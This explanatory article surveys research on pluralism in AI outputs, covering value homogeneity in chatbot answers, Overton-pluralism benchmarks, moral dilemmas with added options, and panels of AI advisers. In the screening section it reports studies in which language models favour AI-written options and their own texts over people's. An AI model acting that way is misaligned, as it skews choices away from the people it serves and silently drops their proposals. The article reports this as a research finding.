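A refusal matters less to Ann if she can borrow elsewhere. If three lenders each picked one of the two models by coin flip, the chance that all three would refuse her would be one in eight. If they all bought the same model from one supplier, the chance would be one in two. Upstart supplies the same model to several banks and investors, although their approval rules differ. An applicant like Ann may benefit more from variety among lenders than from any one lender choosing its model carefully.

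## Chatbot answers and the values they leave out

Ann might do better with a lender that uses a different model. Someone unhappy with a chatbot's advice can also ask another chatbot, or ask the same one again, but the new answer often rests on the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. A chatbot that offers only the secular reply leaves religious users without an answer they would choose.

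### Why asking again changes so little

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a random draw picks one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is by giving a token with probability p a weight of p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the draw almost always pick the most likely token.

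Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the grieving user a secular reply 96% of the time and a religious one 4% of the time. Four independent replies will include a religious one only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). The four may still look varied, since "Healing takes time", "be patient with yourself", "talk to a friend" and "grief has no timetable" share hardly any words, though all are secular. Most of the random draws in an answer affect its wording rather than its values, so a higher temperature mostly changes the wording. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from zero to one and found that the range of values did not rise steadily with temperature.

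Raising the temperature does more to increase the variety of ideas. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared five small open models with people on creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope. A person's idea counted as covered if a model produced something close to it in meaning, so "lasso cattle" covers "lasso cows and steer". On that task, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased the share of human ideas covered from 21% to 50%. An equally large sample of other people's ideas covered 89%. The models fell furthest behind on unusual ideas, and adding more models helped less and less.

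The way developers train chatbots is one likely cause of the sameness. They usually reward answers that people rate highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply, a model gets the highest average reward by giving it every time, not 60% of the time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* explains the sameness more favourably, attributing most of the apparent loss of variety to the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful content and to longer answers that combine the content of several shorter ones. Two trained answers can then resemble each other because each mentions both faith and time.

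Different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that single models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. In its main example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time and seemed to give just two kinds of answer, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, fewer than sculptors or pickpockets, and the answers included many rarer images, such as candles and glaciers.

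Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the original test for similarity was too easy to pass. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed it. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so those answers were still somewhat similar. But nobody had measured how much people's own metaphors vary.

The rare metaphors matter to anyone building an option set, because a model that sometimes produces them can produce more on request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Without that change, much of the variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors in one answer. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river, so four picked at random would all use a river about half the time.

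### Four answers for 15,000 people

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured values directly, whereas metaphors reveal little about them. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions.

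The team chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. About 70% of them concerned these two dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote candidate answers to each prompt. The team picked three of them, one at each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth option was Llama's default answer. The polling firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of the four answers for each.

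A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores on each dimension. They then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify each reply by which side of the balanced answer it fell on. Its classifications matched the team's own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

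In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers almost all scored as secular-rational and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. A person's scores counted as a match if they were at least as high as the models' lowest score on each dimension, so the figure doesn't measure how many individual answers people would have liked. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

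The 41% figure calls for caution because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, the average American's score on each dimension would rest on fewer than three choices. Someone who picked at random three times would score exactly "balanced" only 26% of the time, so chance probably accounts for part of the spread. Each model's score averages its answers to all the relevant prompts, so chance affects it much less.

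Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two of the four places. That is a good reason when measuring people's values, but the default's popularity matters to someone deciding whether to show users an option set. Americans preferred the default to three deliberately varied alternatives most of the time, but wanted something else 39% of the time. A set that includes the default serves both preferences, for the same reason that a set of hospital sites should include the cheapest.

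The study's test of option sets avoids noisy personal scores by comparing two ways of generating answers. When the models produced four separate answers at temperature 1, the set included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then had one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, although the instruction named no particular value.

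They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. It works because the first three answers are part of the model's input when it writes the fourth, whereas answers sampled separately cannot influence one another. Even so, 40% of the new sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

Training on answers from many models worked less well than asking one model for varied answers and training on those. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions using PRISM, an earlier dataset of answers that people around the world received from 21 models. An AI judge picked which answers to prefer. The trained models beat their original versions on the intended value only about as often as chance would predict. Training on diverse sets from a single model raised the win rate to roughly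 70–90%.

The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Most first-round sets contained three deliberately diverse answers and one default. Paid annotators chose among the answers, and developers can use their choices to train later models. A chatbot's users may benefit from that training without ever seeing a set.

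The 21 models in the value study date from early 2025 or before, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. The newer models' river metaphors suggest that some sameness remains. Tests of how many viewpoints a single answer covers provide more direct evidence about newer models and values.

### Four answers or one long one

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. All the reasonable answers to a question form its Overton window, a term from politics for the range of ideas the public accepts at a given time. A set of answers is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window. A single answer also qualifies if it combines them all.

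A set of answers and a single answer that surveys several views are useful for different things. Someone who asks for a wedding toast can read out one of four toasts. A single reply explaining that some families like a blessing and others prefer a joke would not give them a toast. For a question about gun control, a survey may be more useful because it can explain exactly where the views conflict. But a survey gives the user nothing to choose from, and the model determines how much space each view gets. Most research on Overton pluralism tests single answers that survey views in this way.

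Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench. They gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a list of 60, on topics from tariffs to whether soulmates are real. Participants wrote down their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on statements that other participants had written. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. The score for one question is

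coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints in W(x)

and a model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six viewpoints on the gun-control question, so its answer scored 0.33. The same answer scores 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by how many people hold it. The other seven models' answers covered none of the viewpoints. The table gives the results for all 60 questions.

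| Answers | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints count by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| One that covers only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models' answers together | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Eight answers together covered far more viewpoints than one answer did, which supports showing people a set. But part of that gain is probably luck, because a group that rates eight answers has eight chances to give an average of 4 or more. Luck matters most in small groups, and many of these groups were tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the question on firing government workers produced 19 viewpoints.

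Small groups can also make the unweighted score misleading. On a question about Russia as an ally, three models covered four of the eight viewpoints, but less than 7% of participants held those four, or about one person per viewpoint. Covering the four largest groups would have earned the same score. Weighting fixes this problem but makes minority views count for very little.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested three newer models on the 15 political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, all below o4-mini's 0.36. Newer models were therefore not clearly more pluralistic by late 2025. The automated scores had ranked the original models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88, but overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with automated judges, since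 it found that language models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion and misread concessions, where a writer grants a point before arguing against it.

### Training models to cover more

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains models to list several perspectives and then summarise them. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. The training then makes answers like those that scored above average more likely.

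The score gives up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for a consistent format. Suppose a question has five reference perspectives and the model lists six. The program pairs each reference with at most one listed perspective, so three matches give a coverage of 3/5. If two of the six are nearly the same, uniqueness is 5/6.

| Model | Coverage of reference perspectives | Adjusted OvertonBench |
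|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with a request for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, with no such request | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, with a request for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model outscored GPT-5.4 on questions like those it trained on, but not on OvertonBench. The OvertonBench scores came from an AI judge on an altered version of the test, so they are not comparable with the human scores above. In the first test, the reference perspectives came from a language model, although people reviewed them. High coverage there means that a model listed much the same views as another model, and both could have left out the same ones.

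Fu and colleagues found that results depended on the balance between rewards for uniqueness and coverage. With no reward for uniqueness, answers kept getting longer, because extra text could raise coverage without adding a new view. When the two had equal weight, a smaller model's coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference perspectives. As with hospital sites and diets, a set of options can be more varied and still include fewer that anyone wants.

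VISPA, a system from Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, gets several perspectives from a model without retraining it. It has a list of 31 values, including tradition, fairness and karma, and a classifier picks the six most relevant to the question. For each value, VISPA adjusts the model's internal state while it writes:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the model, v is a direction that separates text that supports the value from text that opposes it, and λ sets how strongly h is pushed along v. This produces six drafts, one for each value, and another model merges them into a single answer.

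Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on health dilemmas and measured the percentage of reference values that each answer covered. They compared VISPA with Ethos, which asks a model to play several roles, and with a variant of VISPA that used six random values.

| Model that merges the drafts | Ordinary answer | Ethos | Six random values | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
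| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 30.2 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 37.9 |

VISPA did better than the ordinary answer every time but worse than Ethos on both Qwen models. Most of its gain came from writing several drafts with different values, since six random values did nearly as well as the six it selected. In a small test, two human raters compared VISPA's and Ethos's answers to 100 scenarios. They preferred VISPA in 55% of the comparisons and Ethos in 15%, with ties in the rest.

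One of the paper's examples shows the limits of a fixed list of values. For the scenario of destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the reference values are protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. Neither property nor the environment appears by name among the 31 values on its list, so the answer can address them only if a draft written for another value happens to mention them. A user who saw the six drafts might notice the gap, but VISPA shows only the merged answer.

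### Which views belong in the set

Coverage scores like these do not fall when an answer includes a view that almost nobody holds or that the evidence contradicts, so a model could score well by listing every view it can produce. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that coverage must come with a check that people support each view or regard it as defensible. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a weak claim gets the same standing as a strong one.

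Researchers can partly answer this by also measuring precision, the share of an answer's views that belong in the window. If an answer lists ten views and only three are in the window, its precision is 30%, even if those three are all the views the window contains. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest telling users how much support each view has, though they note that language models are not good at this. In OvertonBench's gun-control example, users would learn that about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and about 5% held a particular mixed position.

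However, popularity is a poor test of which values to include. The 40 households that would lose their homes at hospital site A are a tiny part of the city, so a rule that dropped rare views could delete theirs. A factual claim can also be popular and wrong, so a designer can set a standard of evidence for such claims. To learn which values matter, the designer can ask the people the decision affects, as the researchers in Bochum did before they searched for energy plans. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* also notes that the reference views depend on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. OvertonBench's window came entirely from people in the United States, and the same questions would probably produce a different one in India.

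### When a view becomes a caricature

A model can include a view and still represent it badly. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a broad group or outlook can flatten it into a stereotype. For example, the judge's instructions in the value study associate survival values with economic security but also with ethnocentrism and low tolerance. A parent who asks for career advice may care a lot about a steady income and have no hostility to foreigners. If the only "survival" answer in the set combines security with hostility, the parent will reject it, and a developer may wrongly conclude that nobody wants advice about security.

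The best safeguard is to ask people who hold the view, as OvertonBench does. It counts a viewpoint as covered only if the people who hold it feel that the answer mostly represents them, so a crude summary should fail. The automated tests of Fu's models and VISPA check whether an answer contains a reference view, so a caricature might pass. The value study falls between the two. Its team picked the survey answers by hand, and people in all five countries chose traditional and survival ones, so at least some of those answers were acceptable. But only an AI judge assessed the sets that models produced on request, and nobody asked religious users whether the traditional answers sounded like them.

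The same safeguard could work with a set of answers. A user who finds a traditional answer clumsy can say what is wrong with it, and the model can try again. That is harder with a merged answer, where each view may get only a sentence.

### One reply at a time

Chatbots normally give one reply. Reading four to every message would be tiresome, and most requests, such as converting miles to kilometres, do not involve conflicting values. Even for the value study's prompts, the default answer was popular enough that many users would have gained nothing from seeing more.

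A chatbot could offer several options only when they differ in a way that matters to the user. The five models that answered with several metaphors to choose from did something similar without being told to. For a wedding toast, a chatbot could give its default first and add two short alternatives, one religious and one humorous. The default would still have an advantage because it comes first, but a user who wanted a blessing would know that one was available.

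Follow-up questions help only users who know what they want. Someone who wants a religious reply can ask for one, and the chatbot will usually write it, but the planner who saw only site A had no reason to ask about evictions. A follow-up can also narrow the range of views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people make in online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. A user who mentions their faith may get a reply that suits them better, but they also become less likely to see views they had not considered.

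## Moral dilemmas with more than two options

People often describe a moral problem to a chatbot as a choice between two actions. A chatbot that considers only those two is little help to someone whose best option is a third. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people and language models choose when there are four options. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas. A person faces the choice in 156 of them, which GPT-5 wrote from film plots. An AI system faces it in the other 151, which come from the 3,000 dilemmas about risky AI behaviour in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025).

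Each dilemma has two original options and two added ones, a compromise and a reframed alternative. The compromise must keep at least one moral aim from each original option and include a concrete rule for trading off those aims. The reframed alternative must bring in a new principle, someone the original options ignored, or a different timescale or institution.

Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient is fine, and the colleague, a close friend who could lose her job, begs the nurse to keep quiet.

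| Option | Action |
|---|---|
| A (original) | Report the error today |
| B (original) | Say nothing |
| C (compromise) | Give the friend until Friday to report it herself, and report it if she does not |
| D (reframed) | Ask the hospital to replace the confusing label that caused the error, without naming anyone |

Option C keeps the honesty of A and some of the loyalty of B, with the Friday deadline as its rule. Option D shifts the question from one friend to the hospital's labels. It could protect future patients from the same mistake, a benefit that a nurse torn between A and B might never have considered.

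Five people judged each dilemma, and Choi and colleagues recorded the most common choice. They also tested 15 language models. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each group chose an addition.

| Chooser and author of the additions | Compromise | Reframed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, additions by people | 34.8 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| People, additions by GPT-5 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 62.2 |
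| Models, additions by people | 25.9 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| Models, additions by GPT-5 | 52.1 | 29.9 | 82.0 |

Two of the four options are additions, a compromise and a reframed alternative, so random picking would select an addition half the time. People's preference for the additions was therefore modest, and it came entirely from the compromises, since they chose reframed alternatives about a quarter of the time, the same as chance. In the film dilemmas about safety, both people and models seldom chose compromises or reframed alternatives.

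The evidence about people is limited. Only 25 people took part in the choice experiment, and each dilemma received only five judgements. With 164 dilemmas in one group and 143 in the other, the true difference between the groups, measured at 60% and 62%, could be about ten points in either direction. People and GPT-5 also wrote additions for different dilemmas, which may account for some of the models' much larger gap.

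The models' choices also depended on the instructions. The main prompt asked them to consider whether an option was ethical and feasible and whether it would help resolve the conflict, and this last criterion favours compromises. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models in a follow-up test chose additions less often, on average 49% of the time instead of 58%.

### When a model screens the options first

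All 15 models chose GPT-5's additions more often than additions written by people, by between 14 and 52 percentage points. This suggests that a model used to shorten a long list of options before anyone sees it would favour those written by AI.

A council might have ten proposals from residents and ten from a chatbot. If the public would like both kinds equally but the screening model is twice as likely to keep a chatbot's proposal, a shortlist of six will have about four from the chatbot and two from residents. A concern that only one resident raised could easily disappear, and nobody looking at the shortlist would know.

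It is unclear whether the models preferred the added options because AI wrote them. GPT-5 wrote or rewrote the two original options in every dilemma, so when it also wrote the two additions, a preference for AI-written text should not have favoured any of the four. The models still chose an addition 82% of the time, so something else must explain that result. The figure halved when people wrote the additions, which could be due to a preference for AI-written text or to a difference in quality.

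There is some evidence of a difference in quality. In a separate test, 61 evaluators compared additions that people and three models had written for the same dilemmas. The human compromises won 29% of their comparisons and GPT-5's won 58%. Among reframed alternatives, the human ones won 24% and GPT-5's won 68%. A model could reword the human additions without changing what they propose, to test whether wording explains the gap.

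In another setting, models' preferences clearly differed from people's. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, had GPT-4 choose between two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by GPT-4. It chose its own nearly 90% of the time, while human research assistants preferred GPT-4's version only 28% of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, GPT-4 chose its own version 77% of the time and the assistants chose it 60% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied the same problem more recently in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. When models are used in recruitment, they may systematically prefer résumés they wrote themselves, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026).

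Even an unbiased model might judge poorly which options to discard. When people preferred one of the original options, the models in Choi and colleagues' test chose an original only about half the time, no better than chance. A council would do better to have the model group similar proposals and let people read the proposals in each group.

### Whether the additions revealed values or changed them

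Suppose 60 of 100 people would report the nurse's friend when the only alternative is silence, but only 20 would when all four options are available. The 40 who switched may have wanted something like C or D all along, or seeing C and D may have changed their minds about what is right. The drop fits both explanations because, even if everyone's ranking stays the same, adding options can reduce support for an existing one, though it can never increase it.

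Consumer researchers have produced such gains. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated the attraction effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In an experiment from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), people chose between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When the researchers added a plainly worse pen, 46% took the elegant one and 2% took the worse one. For the nurse, adding "report the error next month" might similarly make "report it today" more attractive.

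Simonson (1989) showed in *Choice Based on Reasons* that an option can also gain support by becoming the middle one, called the compromise effect. Simonson and Tversky offered people cameras at $170 and $240, and the choices split evenly. When the options also included a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% chose the cheapest.

Neither effect is universal. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found the attraction effect when numbers described the products, but rarely when people saw pictures of the products or tried them.

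Preferences can also reverse when the options stay the same. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a good chance of a small prize and a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants in the first experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

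In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) used results like these to argue that people often construct a preference while choosing, rather than consulting one they already have. The question they are asked affects what they notice. Naming a price, for example, draws attention to the size of the prize. This might also be why Longyearbyen's residents built energy plans that cost far more than they later called acceptable.

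MoralAltDataset cannot show how much of its compromises' appeal comes from being in the middle, because the researchers added the middle option itself. A cleaner test would offer one group only A (report today) and C (wait until Friday), and offer a second group B (stay silent) as well. If a larger share of the second group chose C, some of C's appeal would come from having silence on the list.

Choi and colleagues say that the additions changed which values the choices expressed. A language model labelled each option with up to three of 16 values. In the film dilemmas, adding the options raised wisdom's share of the values in GPT-5's choices by 8.4 points and lowered freedom's by 7.1. But the labels alone could produce this result. Choi and colleagues define wisdom partly as sound judgement and careful thought about consequences, which describes most good compromises. A chooser who picks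 more compromises will therefore seem to value wisdom more, even if their values haven't changed.

In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2013) found better evidence of a change. In the usual problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Di Nucci first asked people about a version in which the bystander could also sacrifice themselves. When they then considered the usual problem, 38.7% favoured diverting the trolley, compared with 66.7% normally, according to figures Choi and colleagues quote. Self-sacrifice was no longer an option, so people had not simply switched to it.

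Thinking about self-sacrifice may have given them a reason to change their minds. Someone unwilling to die for the five might doubt their right to make a stranger do so. That seems a better reason than the addition of a $470 camera, which says little about whether the $240 one is worth buying. Option sets can therefore do good by changing people's values as well as revealing them, provided people would stand by the change. A designer could check whether they would by removing the extra option, asking them to choose again and explaining any difference to them.

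### Compromises that fit together

*Robots in the moral loop* notes that many experiments on moral judgement allow only a yes or a no, which hides finer trade-offs. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave people a dilemma with a range of answers. A country is certain to win a war but can end it sooner by bombing civilians, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if the country doesn't bomb, and killing four civilians saves about six soldiers. Killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers.

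Participants could choose either extreme or something in between, and they answered 21 versions with different numbers. Choi and colleagues reported that 71% of the 1,745 participants compromised in at least one condition. The psychologist Joshua Greene had suggested that the thought of killing innocent people sets off an emotional alarm that nothing can outweigh, which would seem to rule out compromises. Greene later replied that his theory does allow them.

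Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. The table shows two inconsistent answers, in millions of lives.

| Version | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sparing one civilian costs 1.5 soldiers | Spare 1 civilian, save 4.5 soldiers | Spare 2.5 civilians, save 2.25 soldiers |
| 2: sparing one civilian costs 3 soldiers | Spare 2.5 civilians, save 1.5 soldiers | Spare 1 civilian, save 6 soldiers |

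In version 1, this person prefers sparing 1 million civilians and saving 4.5 million soldiers to an outcome that is better than their version 2 choice, so they should also prefer the first outcome to that choice. But in version 2 they reject an even better option, which spares the same 1 million civilians and saves 6 million soldiers. No single ranking of the outcomes allows both answers. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this across a series of choices. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) report in *Reply to Greene* that people who compromised had a median of zero violations, and argue that Greene's theory cannot explain such consistent compromises.

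This is good evidence that moral compromises can be consistent, but weaker evidence that people weighed the lives carefully. Someone who always picked the exact midpoint would pass the same test, because those choices fit a single ranking in which an outcome is better when the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved is larger.

Consistent choices also don't show that the ranking existed before the experiment. In Guzmán and colleagues' own theory, the mind builds a ranking for the dilemma at hand, and the ranking fades afterwards. A ranking built this way can be consistent and still partly arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered much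 more, but nearly everyone offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. A reviewer's choices could likewise be consistent but depend on which option came first.

### Advisers who share a person's reasons

Two people can choose the same option for different reasons, and a person may like an adviser's reasons but not the recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

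In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya is having a 30th birthday party, but the user is exhausted and has to prepare for an important presentation on Monday. The table paraphrases each adviser's advice for a user who values caring for friends more than achievement. The last column shows how often people chose each adviser when asked which one they would consult about a similar decision, across all eight dilemmas.

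| What matches the person's values | Advice about the party | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because Maya needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it shows you can perform under pressure | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because you can be a better friend when you are rested | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative decision if it is based on values they share. If so, an option set should include different actions based on the same value, as well as one action for each value.

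A simpler possible explanation is that similar options split their support, as similar candidates can in an election. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. Test readers rated the difference between the reasons in such pairs at only about 3 out of 5, so many participants may have seen two similar replies and one different one. Random picking would have given the dissenting adviser 33%, not much below the actual 40%. The researchers had also written replies that matched neither the person's decision nor their reasons, and adding a fourth adviser to give them would have made the comparison fairer.

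The study also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Of the 121 participants, 107 ranked concern for others above achievement and power, and the dissenting adviser did best in dilemmas that set those values against each other. Some of these people may have wanted to stay home and liked the adviser for giving them an unselfish reason to do so.

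Participants then chose advisers for new, hypothetical tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. The dissenting adviser lost its lead, and no other adviser became a clear favourite. For the same six tasks, people refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they needed advice and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. Those tasks included apologising to a friend and choosing which job applicants to take forward.

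In another task, participants could let an adviser draft a message to a friend or write it themselves. People whose questionnaires showed the strongest priorities between the competing values wrote it themselves 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest. A set of only AI-written options may therefore suit people with strong priorities least, unless they can add their own.

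## Advice from one, three or five AI systems

Park and colleagues gave everyone three advisers, so their study could not show whether the number mattered. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) varied the number in *More Isn't Always Better*. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind, about whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

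For each case, people made a prediction, read the AI advice and then made a final prediction. In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers, whose predictions appeared one after another, each with a short explanation. The advisers were decision trees. For each task, the researchers trained many trees on 500 other cases and kept the 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. These trees were a Rashomon set, a group of models with about the same accuracy, so an adviser in a panel of five was about as accurate as one working alone.

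### Accuracy with larger panels

Before reading any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, though the difference on dating was close to significant.

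This is only weak evidence that a fourth and fifth adviser are useless, because each group had about 30 people. The five-adviser panel was also more tiring, because people had to read 250 explanations in less than an hour.

Anyone who copied a single adviser would have been right 70% of the time. The typical person on the dating task did worse than that, even with three advisers. If the advisers' errors were independent, the majority answer would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The advisers were trees trained on the same records and shared some errors, so the real figures were probably lower.

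### Agreement and dissent

How the advisers split mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three advisers, all cases | 64% | 40% | 45% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
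| Five advisers, all cases | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous panels led some people to give up correct answers. When all three advisers were wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When only two of the three were wrong, the figures were 60%, 75% and 65%. Tsuchiya and Baba call the response to unanimous panels overreliance. But unanimous panels were usually right, and following them made people more accurate on reoffending and dating. Someone who follows advice that is right nine times out of ten may be acting sensibly, even though they will sometimes give up a correct answer.

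One dissenter in a panel of five significantly reduced the majority's influence on judgments about reoffending and dating, but not about income. It reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. On reoffending, people who were initially wrong switched to a correct majority's answer 68% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 35% when one adviser dissented.

People's final predictions were still more accurate than their initial ones when the panel split 4–1 or 2–1. When it split 3–2, accuracy did not improve on any task. People's confidence also fell on the income and reoffending tasks, and Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement confused people.

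Part of the explanation may be that a 3–2 majority carries little information. Suppose every adviser is independently right 70% of the time and all cases are equally hard. Each dissenter then cancels out one supporter, so a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single adviser. A majority of 4–1 or 3–0 is right 93% of the time. Yet on all three tasks, people followed a 3–2 majority less often than other people followed a single adviser, so they may have discounted split panels too heavily.

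However, some cases were harder than others. Advisers tend to split 3–2 on hard cases, where any advice is less reliable and ignoring it does less harm. People's own ratings of how much the AI confused them also barely differed between panels of one, three and five. Because each person received a different random selection of trees, the researchers could separate the effects of confusion and difficulty by comparing people who saw the same case with different splits.

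### Pressure without information

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming to a group. In informational conformity, people take agreement as evidence that the group is right. In normative conformity, they go along to fit in or avoid disapproval. One participant gave an informational reason: "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others said that repeated similar opinions felt like pressure, but the average pressure rating never rose above 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

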